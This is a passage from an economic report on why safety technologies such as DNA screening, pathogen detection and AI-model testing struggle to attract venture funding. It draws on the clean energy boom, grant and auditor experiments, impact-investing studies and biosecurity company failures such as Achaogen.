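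Investors also seem to have become choosier. Van den Heuvel and Popp compared clean energy startups funded before and after Brown's election, using the change among information technology startups to account for the wider economy. Clean energy startups funded in the six months before the election were about 42 percentage points less likely to raise a Series B or C round than those funded in the six months after. But the comparison included only 34 clean energy startups, and when the researchers widened the window to nine months on each side, the estimate fell to 25 points and was no longer statistically significant. The Copenhagen climate summit had also failed a month before the election, so Brown's victory was not the only bad news about demand for clean energy.

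The election is therefore reasonable evidence that investors respond to expected demand. It is weaker evidence that a lack of demand caused the earlier losses, because investors could have cared about both demand and the cost of factories.

The evidence on clean energy's limited upside is easier to interpret. Only 1.6 per cent of clean energy companies with a Series A round returned at least ten times the money, compared with 2.1 per cent in information technology and 2.6 per cent in biotechnology. The gap was wider among the very largest returns. The best clean energy investment, the software company Opower, returned 56 times the Series A money, while 36 information technology companies returned more than 100 times. Van den Heuvel and Popp explain that a social network becomes harder to leave as more people join, and a patent protects a new drug from copies. But electricity from a new kind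 of solar panel is the same as electricity from coal, so the panel's maker has to compete on price.

The two studies' figures are not independent, because both rely on Crunchbase and van den Heuvel and Popp took the assumption of a 12 per cent stake from the other study.

### Why the diagnosis changes the remedy

Suppose a company needs $150 million and twelve years to bring a product to market. If demand then makes the company worth $1 billion, the obstacle is that ordinary venture funds cannot wait that long, and a patient investor or a public research programme could solve the problem. But if the company is then worth only $50 million, a patient investor loses two thirds of the money over those twelve years.

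Gaddy and colleagues recommended patient capital, public research money and shared laboratories, which would help the first company. They also wanted large corporations to buy more startups, so that investors would not have to wait until a product reached full scale. Van den Heuvel and Popp would first create customers, preferably with a carbon tax or tradable emission permits. They would then have governments finance companies whose products can sell but will never earn the huge returns that venture funds look for. Without demand from customers, they argue, public investors will do no better than private ones. In their data, companies that received early public money were more likely to raise a Series A round but no more likely to reach an exit.

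The explanations partly overlap. A carbon tax would make clean energy startups more valuable to utilities and oil companies, so the shortage of buyers that Gaddy and colleagues observed may have resulted from weak demand. But the tax would not make one company's electricity different from another's, and some products would still suit a public investor better than a venture fund.

A DNA supplier that loses money by screening orders would still lose money if a screening company's investors were willing to wait longer for returns, so a rule or a subsidy has to come first.

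### The second wave of climate investment

Climate investment grew again around 2020, this time with a new group of customers. Worldwide venture investment in climate companies was $60.1 billion in 2021, $42.0 billion in 2024 and $43.3 billion in 2025, according to *Climate Tech VC Trends*, a report by the data company PitchBook (MacDonagh and Allaway, 2026). These totals include food, buildings and transport, so they are not directly comparable with the $25 billion of the first boom.

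Climate companies raised $195 billion from 2022 to 2025, while those that exited in the same years were worth $48.3 billion altogether, and venture investors owned only part of them. Investors have not necessarily lost the difference, because many recently funded companies are too young to sell. Exits have also been weak outside the climate sector, and PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* calls their shortage the main challenge for American venture capital as a whole.

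The exit market has begun to recover. MacDonagh and Allaway counted 117 climate exits in 2025, the most since 2021, and their value rose from $5.9 billion in 2024 to $15.8 billion. Latitude Media's *How the 2026 climate tech market is shaping up so far* (2026) describes the first half of 2026 as the busiest six months for exits since 2021. X-energy, which develops small nuclear reactors, listed in April at a valuation of $11.9 billion, and the geothermal company Fervo raised $1.9 billion when it listed in May.

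It is hard to tell whether large companies have become more willing to buy climate startups, because data providers disagree about how the startups exited. PitchBook's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to 79 listings, 22 buyouts and 16 acquisitions. Sightline Climate's *Climate tech investment up 8% in 2025* (2026) attributes the high number of exits that year to acquisitions.

Companies that need a lot of capital have continued to fail. Trellis, a news site about sustainable business, lists the battery maker Northvolt, the battery recycler Li-Cycle and the solar company Sunnova among the notable bankruptcies of 2025. But there were half as many bankruptcies as in 2024, perhaps because the weakest companies had already failed.

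Much of the recent growth comes from AI companies' need for electricity. ImpactAlpha's *AI power demand revives climate tech funding* (2026) puts venture investment in climate companies at $26 billion in the first half of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Developers of data centres that run on clean power received 34 per cent of it, up from 3 per cent. Investment in all other climate companies grew by only about 5 per cent. The number of deals fell by a quarter to a five-year low, so most young companies have benefited little from the recovery.

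Rozmaryn (2026), in *Climate VC fundraising is on track for its worst year since 2015*, gives an example of how a new customer can make a closed plant worth reopening. The owners of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant closed a working reactor in 2019 because it could not compete on price. Five years later Microsoft, which wanted reliable electricity for its data centres and had promised to reduce its emissions, agreed to buy the plant's power for 20 years. The plant is now being prepared to restart. Rozmaryn also cites a PitchBook forecast that specialist climate funds will raise less than $1 billion in 2026, down from more than $10 billion in 2021, even as general investors put money into the same technologies.

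X-energy and Fervo are slow, capital-intensive companies that aim to sell electricity, so their listings support the view that demand was what had been missing. In Heatmap's *How AI Split Climate Tech in Two* (2026), the climate investor Gabriel Kra, when asked, treats it as obvious that the two listings had more to do with data centres than with enthusiasm for clean technology. But the second wave has also had more of the financing that Gaddy and colleagues thought was missing. Debt now provides about a quarter of climate finance, according to Latitude Media, compared with less than a tenth in 2021 and 2022. Because customers and patient money arrived together, it is difficult to say how much either would have achieved alone.

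These figures are also a poor guide to investors' eventual returns. Even when a company lists at a high value, early investors' returns depend on what they paid for their shares and what they receive when they sell them.

### What investors give up for a social purpose

Many investors in the first cleantech boom expected to earn as much as they could elsewhere and left when they did not. Others accept a lower return from the start. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) estimated how much return they give up.

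The study defines an impact fund as one that states it seeks a social or environmental benefit as well as a profit, so a fund that buys shares in solar companies purely to make money does not qualify. The data cover about 24,000 investments by some 3,500 pension funds, banks, foundations and other investors in 4,659 venture and growth funds that started between 1995 and 2014. Of these funds, 159 were impact funds.

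The simple averages make impact funds look worse than they were. Traditional funds earned 11.6 per cent a year on average and impact funds 3.7 per cent, but the medians were much closer, at 7.4 and 6.4 per cent. A small group of traditional funds made enormous profits during the internet boom of the late 1990s, when there were few impact funds. After allowing for starting year, industry, region and how many funds the manager had already raised, Barber and colleagues estimated the gap at 4.7 percentage points a year. They had annual returns for only 76 of the impact funds.

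Investors in impact funds could have earned less because the funds did worse than expected, not because they knowingly accepted a lower return. "Impact Investing" therefore also examines what investors chose before the results were known. It predicts the return an investor could reasonably have expected from each fund, given the record at the time, and compares the funds each investor chose with the others raising money that year. If investors are as likely to choose an impact fund with an expected return of 9 per cent as a similar traditional fund with an expected return of 12 per cent, they are in effect giving up 3 percentage points a year for the social purpose. By this method, investors as a whole accepted expected returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points lower for impact funds.

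If an investor puts $100 million into a traditional fund at 10 per cent a year, it grows to $259 million in ten years. If the return is 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points lower, it grows to between $184 million and $206 million, so the investor gives up $53 million to $75 million. Not all of that necessarily pays for social benefits, because some may be lost through a poor choice of companies.

Investors varied a great deal in how much return they would give up. Development organisations, banks, insurers and public pension funds accepted relatively large reductions. Banks may have done so to satisfy American rules that encourage them to invest in local communities. Investors accepted smaller reductions if they were subject to laws that limit their freedom to invest for non-financial reasons, such as the American law on private pensions. A founder looking for patient money would therefore do better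 to ask who invests in a fund than to rely on the fund's description of itself.

Impact funds were also somewhat smaller, with a median size of $83 million compared with $102 million. A modest exit contributes more towards a fund's target return when the fund is smaller or the target is lower. An $83 million fund that aims to double its money and owns 12 per cent of its companies at exit needs those companies to be worth a combined $1.4 billion, compared with $5 billion for the $200 million fund that aimed to triple its money.

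Barber and colleagues did not measure whether the funds achieved their social aims, and they had no category for safety technology. The impact funds they studied worked on the environment, poverty, regional development and similar goals, and 23 per cent focused on Africa. In a preliminary comparison, investors gave up the most return for environmental benefits, poverty reduction and support for women and minorities. They showed no reliable extra interest in funds for health, education and other social infrastructure. Investors might still accept lower returns to prevent a pandemic, but these results are not enough to conclude that they would give up 3 percentage points a year.

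### Which features carry over to safety technology

Among safety technologies, DNA screening most clearly shares clean energy's dependence on government policy. A screening company could lose most of its expected market if a government dropped a proposed rule, much as clean energy startups lost theirs when the emissions bill failed. Screening software is cheap to develop, but that would not protect the company, since digital energy companies also needed little capital and their exit rate still fell.

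The same warning applies to firms that test AI models, because these firms are also cheap to start but need somebody to keep paying for the tests. Pathogen detectors are more like cleantech hardware, so their makers could need both a guaranteed customer and investors who can wait for returns.

Cybersecurity has more in common with Nest and Opower than with the typical cleantech company. Much of it is software, the buyer gets a direct benefit, and a vendor can offer something its rivals do not. The poor average return in cleantech is therefore a bad guide to security companies as a group, although it may still be relevant to a security product that mainly protects people other than the buyer.

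All three fields could also face pressure on prices, though this would be because buyers cannot judge quality, not because the products are identical.

The recovery in clean energy may be harder for safety companies to copy. Fervo's electricity is just as clean if Google buys it only to keep its servers running, but safety companies may have to change their products to suit customers who buy them for reasons other than safety. For example, a hospital might pay for a detector that identifies common infections quickly, and the manufacturer could then improve it for those infections and drop the slower test that would have found an unknown virus.

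## Experiments on grants, investors and auditors

The clean energy record shows how venture-backed companies fared, but not how the same companies would have fared with a different funder or customer. A company that wins a grant may do well because of the money, or because officials picked a company that would have done well anyway. Researchers can largely rule out the second explanation by comparing applicants that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, or groups formed by lottery, because the two groups start out alike.

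Economists have used these methods to study energy startups, military suppliers, venture investors and pollution auditors, but not safety startups as a group. The results are useful here only to the extent that safety startups operate under similar conditions.

### Small grants to energy startups

The US government's main programme for supporting innovation at small firms is Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), which Congress created in 1982. It spent about $2.5 billion in 2017. At the Department of Energy in 2013, a first award of up to $150,000 paid for about nine months of work to show that an idea was feasible. Winners could then apply for a second award of up to $1 million. The government takes no shares in the companies it funds.

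Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used the department's confidential rankings of applicants to measure the awards' effects. Each competition covers a topic, such as solar-powered desalination or getting more oil out of tar sands, and officials rank the firms that apply. A separate office then decides how many will receive money. A typical competition has about ten applicants and one or two winners. The officials who rank the firms do not know the cutoff in advance, so they would find it hard to lift a favourite just above it.

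The first award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the research, reports a rise from 10 per cent to 19 per cent, with most of the effect within two years. If the department gave 100 such awards, it would spend $15 million and about nine more firms would raise venture capital, at a cost of roughly $1.7 million per additional firm. Some of the other firms would benefit in other ways.

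Patents and revenue rose too, but estimates of how much vary widely. In its summary of the research, the National Academies' *The Impact of the DOE SBIR/STTR Programs* reports an increase of at least 30 per cent in patents weighted by later citations. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), a follow-up covering more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013, estimates that increase at about 250 per cent. Using census records for some of these firms, the follow-up also found that winners had about 19 per cent more employees and 15 per cent more revenue than they would have had without the award. The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

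An award could attract investors by acting as a seal of approval, by leaving the firm with more cash, or by paying for a prototype. Howell's evidence best supports the prototype explanation. Among firms with the same award status, those that officials ranked higher did no better, which suggests the rankings contained little useful information about quality. Nearly all of the about thirty venture investors Howell interviewed also said the awards did not work as a seal of approval. If cash alone mattered, the second award should have helped at least as much per dollar, but it had little or no effect on venture funding.

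One winner, Oscilla Power of Seattle, was developing a way to generate electricity from ocean waves. It won a first award in May 2011 for engineering, modelling and prototype tests, and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive told Howell that the test results helped it raise the money. The award paid for the kind of early trial that Kerr and colleagues showed can make an unattractive project worth funding.

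A company developing a pathogen detector could benefit in the same way, since investors may doubt that the device works. A prototype would help less for a company that sells DNA screening software, because investors may already believe that the software works and doubt only that anyone will pay for it.

The results by sector are somewhat more encouraging for products with few private buyers. According to NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups*, the first award was most useful in hydropower, carbon capture, efficient buildings and lighting, and car technology, and had no measurable effect in natural gas and coal. Carbon capture resembles safety technology in that most of its benefit goes to people who do not buy it. But a startup that raises money in the hope of a future carbon price may find no customers if none is introduced.

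Howell found that the first award increased the chance of an exit, whereas van den Heuvel and Popp found no such benefit from early public money in the cleantech boom. Howell's comparison of firms on either side of the cut-off deals better with selection, but it covers only one programme and is most reliable for firms close to the cut-off.

The second award may have done so little partly because of who applied for it. Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an overview for the National Bureau of Economic Research, that almost 40 per cent of first-award winners never applied for the second, and that a disproportionate number of those had raised venture capital. The rules excluded firms that had changed their business strategy or were more than half owned by investors.

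A government that wants to hold safety companies to their purpose might choose the first of those rules deliberately. Howell's evidence suggests that such conditions can drive away companies with other sources of money, which are the most likely to face investor pressure to change course. The grant would then have the most influence over companies with no other funding.

None of these figures shows whether anybody used the technology. Howell had no data on deployment and used revenue as a rough substitute. The National Academies report a related criticism from the economist Adam Jaffe, who pointed out that such grants are justified by their benefits to others, while most evaluations measure what happens to the recipient. In work for the same review, Myers and Lanahan tried to capture benefits to others by also counting patents from other firms in the same technology. They used the fact that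 some states automatically add money to federal awards, for reasons that have little to do with project quality. Even a full count of patents would not measure deployment, such as the number of hospitals that had installed a detector.

Raising venture capital is also a doubtful measure of a safety company's success. Investors attracted by a grant might fund the factory that makes the detector, or they might later vote to replace the detector with something more profitable.

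*The causal effects of R&D grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to a European programme for small firms and also found large gains in investment and patenting. However, an earlier study of grants in northern Italy found no overall effect. In the European programme, some firms received an official mark of quality for their project but no money, and they did no better than firms without one. A government that cannot afford to fund a safety startup is therefore unlikely to help it much by endorsing its project. This result may not apply to certificates for finished products, which give customers information they can use when they buy.

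### Asking for a product or asking for ideas

The Department of Energy does not buy the technology it supports through these awards, but the Air Force may. In its traditional competitions, the Air Force specifies a product in detail, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a firm can propose anything it thinks the Air Force might need. Winners of an open award get about $50,000 and three months to find an interested part of the Air Force and report on whether the idea is feasible. Winners of a traditional award get about $150,000 and nine months.

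*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025) compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost in both formats. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined how many won.

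| Outcome after the award | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a traditional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Venture investment | Up 12 points | No effect |
| Any new patent | Up 8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Patent that draws on an unusually wide range of fields | Up 7 points | No effect |
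| More than one further SBIR award | No effect | More likely, but the evidence is weak |

The open awards did better with a third of the money. The estimate for military contracts is imprecise, but it changed little when the researchers varied their assumptions. They also found no benefit from traditional competitions held before 2018, so the new format had not simply taken the best projects away from the old one. One of the researchers, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force, which had a stake in the reform's success.

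Open competitions may have had different results partly because they attracted different firms. Almost 10 per cent of their applicants had already raised venture capital, compared with about 2 per cent in the traditional competitions. To separate the effect of the format from that of the applicants, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a traditional competition and later to an open one. Among these firms, an open award still increased the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points. The effect on venture funding was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the firms' age, size and technology.

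The researchers found a similar pattern inside the traditional programme, where they measured a topic's breadth by how much its proposals differed. Winning on a broad topic led to more patents than winning on a narrow one, but not to clearly more venture investment. The open format itself therefore seems to affect contracts and patents, while its effect on venture funding seems to depend more on which firms apply.

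Howell and colleagues think the open format works because firms know about uses for their technology that the Air Force has not thought of. A firm can adapt a product it is already developing for private customers, then show investors that a very large buyer is interested. Consistent with this explanation, open awards had a larger effect on contracts among firms outside aerospace and defence. The Energy Department's award seems to have helped firms show that their technology worked, whereas the Air Force's helped them show that somebody might buy it. The Air Force's kind of help is closer to what many safety companies lack.

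However, the Air Force is an unusual customer. The Defense Department accounts for about 60 per cent of federal spending on research and development, and a firm that does well can go on to win contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as the weapons maker Anduril did after an open award in 2019. A health agency could copy the competition and still have no comparable contracts to offer afterwards. Investors would probably be less impressed by a $50,000 award from a buyer whose budget might shrink after an outbreak.

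An open call also favours companies that already have something to sell to private customers. That would suit cybersecurity, where a tool that protects a bank may also protect a ministry. But an open call might attract few proposals for a safeguard that no private customer wants, so a government may have to specify such a product and commit to buying it. The poor results of the traditional competitions are a reason to be wary of narrow specifications, but those competitions did not include a promise to buy, so they do not show how a guaranteed order would work.

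The study's measures of success are also awkward for safety companies because Howell and colleagues tracked firms rather than products. A later military contract could be for a different technology from the one in the original proposal, so a startup that gave up on hospital detectors and began supplying sensors for drones would count as a success. That is reasonable for the Air Force, which wanted new suppliers, but a safety company's founders might see the same change as a failure.

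Repeated awards are also harder to interpret outside defence. The Air Force dislikes firms that live on one small research award after another, because the military cannot use their technology without a further contract. But a firm that tests AI models for a government might provide all of its value in its reports. It could win such contracts for ten years without growing, and so resemble the firms the Air Force wants to avoid, while still doing what the government needs.

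### How investors react to a social purpose

Governments can also subsidise investors. Many American states give tax credits to angel investors, individuals who put their own money into young companies. Howell and four co-authors compared states before and after they introduced the credits, and found that the number of angel investments rose by about 18 per cent, but found no increase in jobs or in the number of new high-tech firms. Much of the extra money went to companies with little prospect of growth, and some investors claimed the credit for deals they would have made anyway.

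Professional investors hardly responded when they were looking for very large returns. One told the researchers, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." A tax credit for investing in safety startups would probably have the same weakness, since a discount on shares doesn't make a small market larger.

It is hard to tell from real deals whether investors avoid companies because of their social purpose, since these companies also differ from others in their products, founders and customers. In *ESG Aversion*, Zhang and Zou (2025) instead showed invented startups to 129 American venture investors. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, a common label for investing with aims besides profit. Each investor rated 16 profiles, half with an ESG mission and half purely commercial. A computer assigned the founder's education, the company's revenue and other details at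 random.

The investors knew the profiles were invented, but they had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers used the ratings to match each investor with real startups from partner incubators, so careless answers would lead to poor matches.

Investors rated their likelihood of contacting a commercial startup at 60.7 out of 100 on average. An ESG mission reduced that by 3.1 points, or about 5 per cent. This was about 40 per cent as large as the advantage of having a founder who went to a top university. A good founder or strong sales could therefore easily outweigh the disadvantage of an ESG mission.

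Investors also thought the ESG startups were less likely to be very profitable, by 4.3 points on an average of 52.7, and less likely to want to work with them. They rated the ESG profiles as less informative, even though these contained the same kinds of details as the others. These ratings suggest that investors saw the mission as a sign of a worse investment rather than disliking the cause.

To check, Zhang and Zou let 59 of the investors agree in advance to give up $100 to $500 of a $1,000 prize, which one participant would win, in return for more startup recommendations. They offered some investors an ordinary list and others a list that favoured ESG startups, with an assurance that the matches would be equally good. Only 24 per cent agreed to pay for the ordinary list, but the share was 29 percentage points higher for the ESG list.

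With about 30 investors in each group, that difference is roughly nine people. It is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain. Some investors may also have wanted to look generous, and the investor experiment did not check for this. Zhang and Zou did check for it in a parallel experiment with 409 startup founders, by offering some of them a list that favoured female investors. That list sold no better than the ordinary one.

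Similarly, the founders rated their interest in an investor with an environmental focus about 6 per cent lower than in a purely commercial one, though the effect came mainly from founders whose own companies had no ESG focus. In a follow-up survey of 281 other founders, those who expected such investors to impose costly requirements also expected them to do less for profits. Founders were warier still if they thought an investor's green aims were insincere. A fund that hopes to keep companies focused on safety may therefore appeal mostly to founders who already intend to keep that focus, and have little influence on the rest.

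The venture investors in Zhang and Zou's experiment, like the institutions that Barber and colleagues studied, seemed to value a social purpose, at least when they believed it cost them nothing. But fund managers have to consider profit first when choosing startups, and most of the managers expected a social purpose to reduce profits.

The investors may have been wrong, since Zhang (2023), in *Impact Investing and the Venture Capital Industry*, reports that real startups with a social purpose went on to perform better than others. If so, investors are turning down good companies, and evidence about past returns could change their minds. But the startups weren't randomly assigned a social purpose, and the founders who chose one may have been more capable to begin with.

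It is unclear how an investor would react to a safety startup. The ESG label covers issues as varied as clean air and the make-up of company boards, and an investor who is wary of it might be enthusiastic about a company that stops AI agents from leaking customer data. Investors in the experiment also had to assume that each startup was in an industry they liked, so the experiment could not measure how a shortage of customers would affect their interest. A better test would show investors the same monitoring product with two missions, protecting customers' data and preventing a catastrophe. If the second version attracted less interest, founders would have a financial reason to play down catastrophe prevention, even if it was why they started the company.

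### Auditors whom the factory does not choose

A safety company can also earn revenue by auditing other companies. Economic theory predicts that auditors will be lenient when the companies they audit choose and pay them, as industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat did for their mandatory emissions audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that changed this arrangement for some of the plants. Those plants received a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

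Under the ordinary system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. The reform made them report more truthfully, and they passed far fewer plants that were over the limit. The plants also cut their pollution, which is the most important result for safety because accurate reports protect people only if someone acts on them.

The experiment is much stronger evidence than Ross Anderson's half-dozen disputed security evaluations, because it compares two arrangements in the same industry and place, under the same law. It shows that the conflict of interest can corrupt a whole system of checks, and that changing the auditors' incentives can repair much of the damage.

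The experiment does not show which part of the reform was responsible, since the same plants got all of it at once. The parts probably reinforce each other. Suppose an auditor earns $1,000 by keeping a client happy with a false report, and loses $5,000 in future work if a recheck exposes it. Lying is profitable if the chance of a recheck is below 20 per cent. If the client no longer chooses the auditor, the $1,000 disappears, but the auditor might still save $200 by inventing a reading instead of taking one. Any chance of a recheck above 4 per cent would then make lying unprofitable. On these figures, some auditors would still invent readings if a government changed only who pays them, and would still favour clients if it added only occasional rechecks.

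Rechecks also require something definite to measure. A second inspector can hold a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with the legal limit. A DNA supplier's screening would be fairly easy to recheck, because an inspector could place disguised orders for dangerous sequences and count how many got through. For AI models there is often no agreed limit to compare a result with, and a second team would need the same access to the model as the first. A regulator could also penalize the plants in Gujarat. A developer that faces no penalty for a bad result has less reason to fix the problem, even if the tester is honest.

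The experiment did not test whether the auditors would have made good investments, and the reform could make them less attractive to investors. A startup can grow quickly by winning customers from its rivals when customers choose their auditor, but if a central body assigns the work, the startup gets a share of a fixed pool. Suppose 20 AI developers each pay $1 million a year into a pool that supports five testing firms. Each firm would have $4 million in yearly revenue and, at six times revenue, would be worth $24 million. A venture fund with a 12 per cent stake would get back less than $3 million from a sale. A nonprofit or a staff-owned firm could operate on that revenue for decades, but few venture funds would want to pay its start-up costs.

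## The market for biosecurity

A biosecurity company has to earn money in years without an outbreak, when some products have customers and others have almost none.

### Who could pay

Vaccines and antibodies sell most easily when the disease is already common. Health services and insurers pay for protection against influenza every year. Nobody catches smallpox now, so only a government that fears an attack has a reason to buy a smallpox drug. Investors will put a lot of money into preventing a common disease. RQ Bio, which develops long-acting antibodies to protect high-risk patients from flu, raised $115 million in a Series A round, according to Bionity's *RQ Bio sichert sich 115 Mio. US-Dollar für Grippe-Prophylaxe*.

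A company can also seek an everyday market for a drug that might help in a pandemic. The Biotech Times' *Ethris secures €30M EIB loan to advance mRNA antiviral ETH47* (2026) reports that Ethris, a Munich company, will use a €30 million loan from the European Investment Bank to test its antiviral in people with asthma and chronic lung disease. An EU scheme for health emergencies supports the loan, but the drug could earn money without an emergency.

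Pathogen monitoring means testing wastewater, air or patients' samples for signs of disease. A hospital might pay for a few days' warning of a winter surge, because it could then arrange extra staff. But when a town is the first to detect a new virus, the warning mostly helps other places. National governments therefore pay for most monitoring.

The natural customer for DNA screening is the firm that makes the DNA, but that firm loses money by screening unless a rule, subsidy or liability makes screening worth the cost.

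Clean indoor air has more private buyers. Say an office of 100 people loses 300 working days a year to colds and flu, at $250 a day. Filters that prevented a tenth of those absences would save the employer $7,500 a year, so they would be worth buying at $5,000. A landlord who bought them would recover the money only if tenants agreed to a higher rent. Government money has mostly gone elsewhere. Rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* argues that American biodefence programmes needlessly limit what they can fund, and recommends that officials survey non-drug technologies that work against any pathogen.

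### One buyer with an unsteady budget

A single government often accounts for most of the demand for products aimed at rare or deliberate outbreaks. Baker (2026), in *Emergent BioSolutions Gets $60m in Smallpox Contracts*, reports that the US health department ordered about $54 million of CNJ-016, a treatment for complications of smallpox vaccination. A foreign government's orders for smallpox vaccine from Emergent, announced at the same time, came to $6.6 million.

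A large contract can still leave the supplier insecure. Defense Daily's *Contract Award* describes a one-year agreement, with no option for the government to extend, for the American armed forces to buy up to $49.3 million of Valneva's vaccine against Japanese encephalitis. Startups also compete with organisations that have long experience of government work. Battelle, a large research contractor, was the only winner of a contract worth up to $93.3 million to reduce biological threats (Battelle, 2026).

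*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes American spending on disease monitoring as rising in each crisis and shrinking afterwards. The federal government put about $500 million into a national wastewater system between 2021 and 2024, all of it from emergency funds. The system now covers about 42 per cent of the population and can give four to seven days' warning of a surge in cases, but it tests mainly for known pathogens and has never had a permanent budget.

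Even the boom was small by venture standards, at $500 million over four years, or $125 million a year. A company that won a quarter of that market would have about $31 million in yearly revenue and, at six times revenue, would be worth less than $190 million. A $200 million fund would need 28 sound but modest companies of roughly that value.

COVID testing briefly brought in far more money. The table compares the reported revenue, in millions of dollars, of two testing companies and one stockpile supplier.

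| Company | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ginkgo Bioworks (biosecurity only) | 201 | 334 | 108 | 53 |
| Cue Health | 618 | 483 | 71 | Bankrupt in May |
| SIGA Technologies | 134 | 111 | 140 | 139 |

Ginkgo's main business was engineering microbes for other companies, but in 2022 biosecurity, chiefly COVID testing in schools, brought in 70 per cent of its revenue. Once schools stopped testing, biosecurity revenue fell by 84 per cent in two years. Ginkgo kept a smaller business monitoring pathogens, including at airports, and could still rely on its main business.

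Cue Health sold little besides a portable COVID test. In 2020 the US Defense Department gave it a $481 million contract to expand production. It listed on the stock market in 2021, when demand was near its peak, and closed less than three years later. As demand fell, its sales dropped by 85 per cent in 2023. Then, in May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned people not to use its COVID tests, because Cue had changed them without permission and they might give false results.

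SIGA sells a smallpox drug, mostly to the American government's emergency stockpile. The drug expires, so the government has to keep replacing it, and the mpox outbreak of 2022 brought orders from other countries as well. SIGA's revenue has been much steadier than that of the testing companies, but it has hardly grown. SIGA is a listed company and has paid out profits as dividends. A venture fund with a stake in a similar private company would need to sell that stake for many times what it paid, which is hard when the company has one main customer and flat sales.

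### Achaogen and the antibiotic that hardly sold

Achaogen developed plazomicin, an antibiotic for severe infections that resist other drugs. The venture firm Venrock invested in 2004, and the company was worth over $1 billion in July 2017, according to Fortune (2019). BioCentury's *Cipla's withdrawal of antibiotic marketing application latest sign of AMR market failure* (2020) reports that Achaogen raised more than $500 million from private investors and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the American agency that pays for drugs for health emergencies.

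Before its drug was approved, Achaogen depended on grants and investors. In the first quarter of 2018 it received $2.1 million in contract revenue, all from the US government and the Gates Foundation, and spent $46.0 million (Achaogen, 2018).

The FDA approved Achaogen's drug plazomicin in June 2018. Sales for the rest of the year were $783,000, while the company's operating loss for 2018 was more than $189 million, according to MedCity News. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. According to Hogan Lovells (2020), the law firm that handled the sales, the Indian drug company Cipla bought some of the rights to plazomicin for $4.65 million plus possible later payments, and Xuanzhu bought the Chinese rights for $4.5 million.

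Half a year is a short time to launch a drug, but there were reasons to expect sales to stay low. Regulators had approved plazomicin only for a small group of patients. Doctors also hold new antibiotics in reserve, because bacteria become resistant to drugs in frequent use. Keeping plazomicin in stock may make a hospital much safer, but Achaogen earned money only when a doctor used it.

Other companies had similar trouble. BioWorld reports an estimate that all but two of the antibiotics launched in the United States over the previous decade sold less than $150 million a year, barely enough to keep them on the market. Tetraphase, once worth $1.8 billion, also won approval for an antibiotic in 2018, but its owners sold the company in 2020 after heavy losses, according to *Current economic and regulatory challenges in developing antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria*.

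*Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin* (Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth, 2024) uses Achaogen's public accounts to study why the company failed. It says that most small companies behind an antibacterial drug approved since 2010 have gone bankrupt or left investors with a loss. It concludes that drugs like plazomicin, which are approved for a small number of patients with severe infections, cannot succeed commercially in the current American market.

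The public also got little for its money. Cipla withdrew its application to sell plazomicin in the European Union in 2020 because meeting the regulator's requirements would have cost too much. Wells and her co-authors found that neither the Indian nor the Chinese buyer had sold the drug widely. Achaogen had achieved everything a research funder could ask for, but most patients still could not get the drug.

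### How a government can create a market

CIDRAP's *Achaogen bankruptcy raises worry over antibiotic pipeline* (2019) distinguishes "push" from "pull" funding. Push funding pays for research. Achaogen received $2.4 million of it in 2018 from CARB-X, a nonprofit that funds new antibiotics. Pull funding rewards a finished product by raising what its maker can expect to earn.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise, made before a product exists, to buy it if it works. A vaccine might cost $300 million to develop, have a 30 per cent chance of working and sell only if there is an outbreak. If the chance of an outbreak in the next ten years is 40 per cent, the company has a 12 per cent chance of selling anything, and needs $2.5 billion in profit from those sales to break even on average. If a government promises to buy a working vaccine whether or not there is an outbreak, the chance of sales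 rises to 30 per cent and the profit needed falls to $1 billion. The promise also protects the company from a single buyer that waits until the development money is spent and then offers little more than the cost of manufacture.

Such commitments have had mixed results. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers then supplied them on a large scale. But the vaccines were already well advanced in development, so this is stronger evidence that commitments can expand production than that they can lead to new inventions. In July 2020 the American government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a COVID vaccine if regulators authorised it. Pfizer delivered, but it was a rich company and could expect plenty of other buyers during a pandemic.

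Small companies may not survive long enough to be paid. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy defences against biological and similar attacks. VaxGen, a small company developing an anthrax vaccine, won an early contract for $877 million, to be paid only on delivery. It had technical problems and missed a deadline for starting a trial, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006. Congress created BARDA that year to pay for development in stages. The government supported SIGA in both ways, funding much of its research and agreeing in 2011 to buy its smallpox drug, seven years before regulators approved it.

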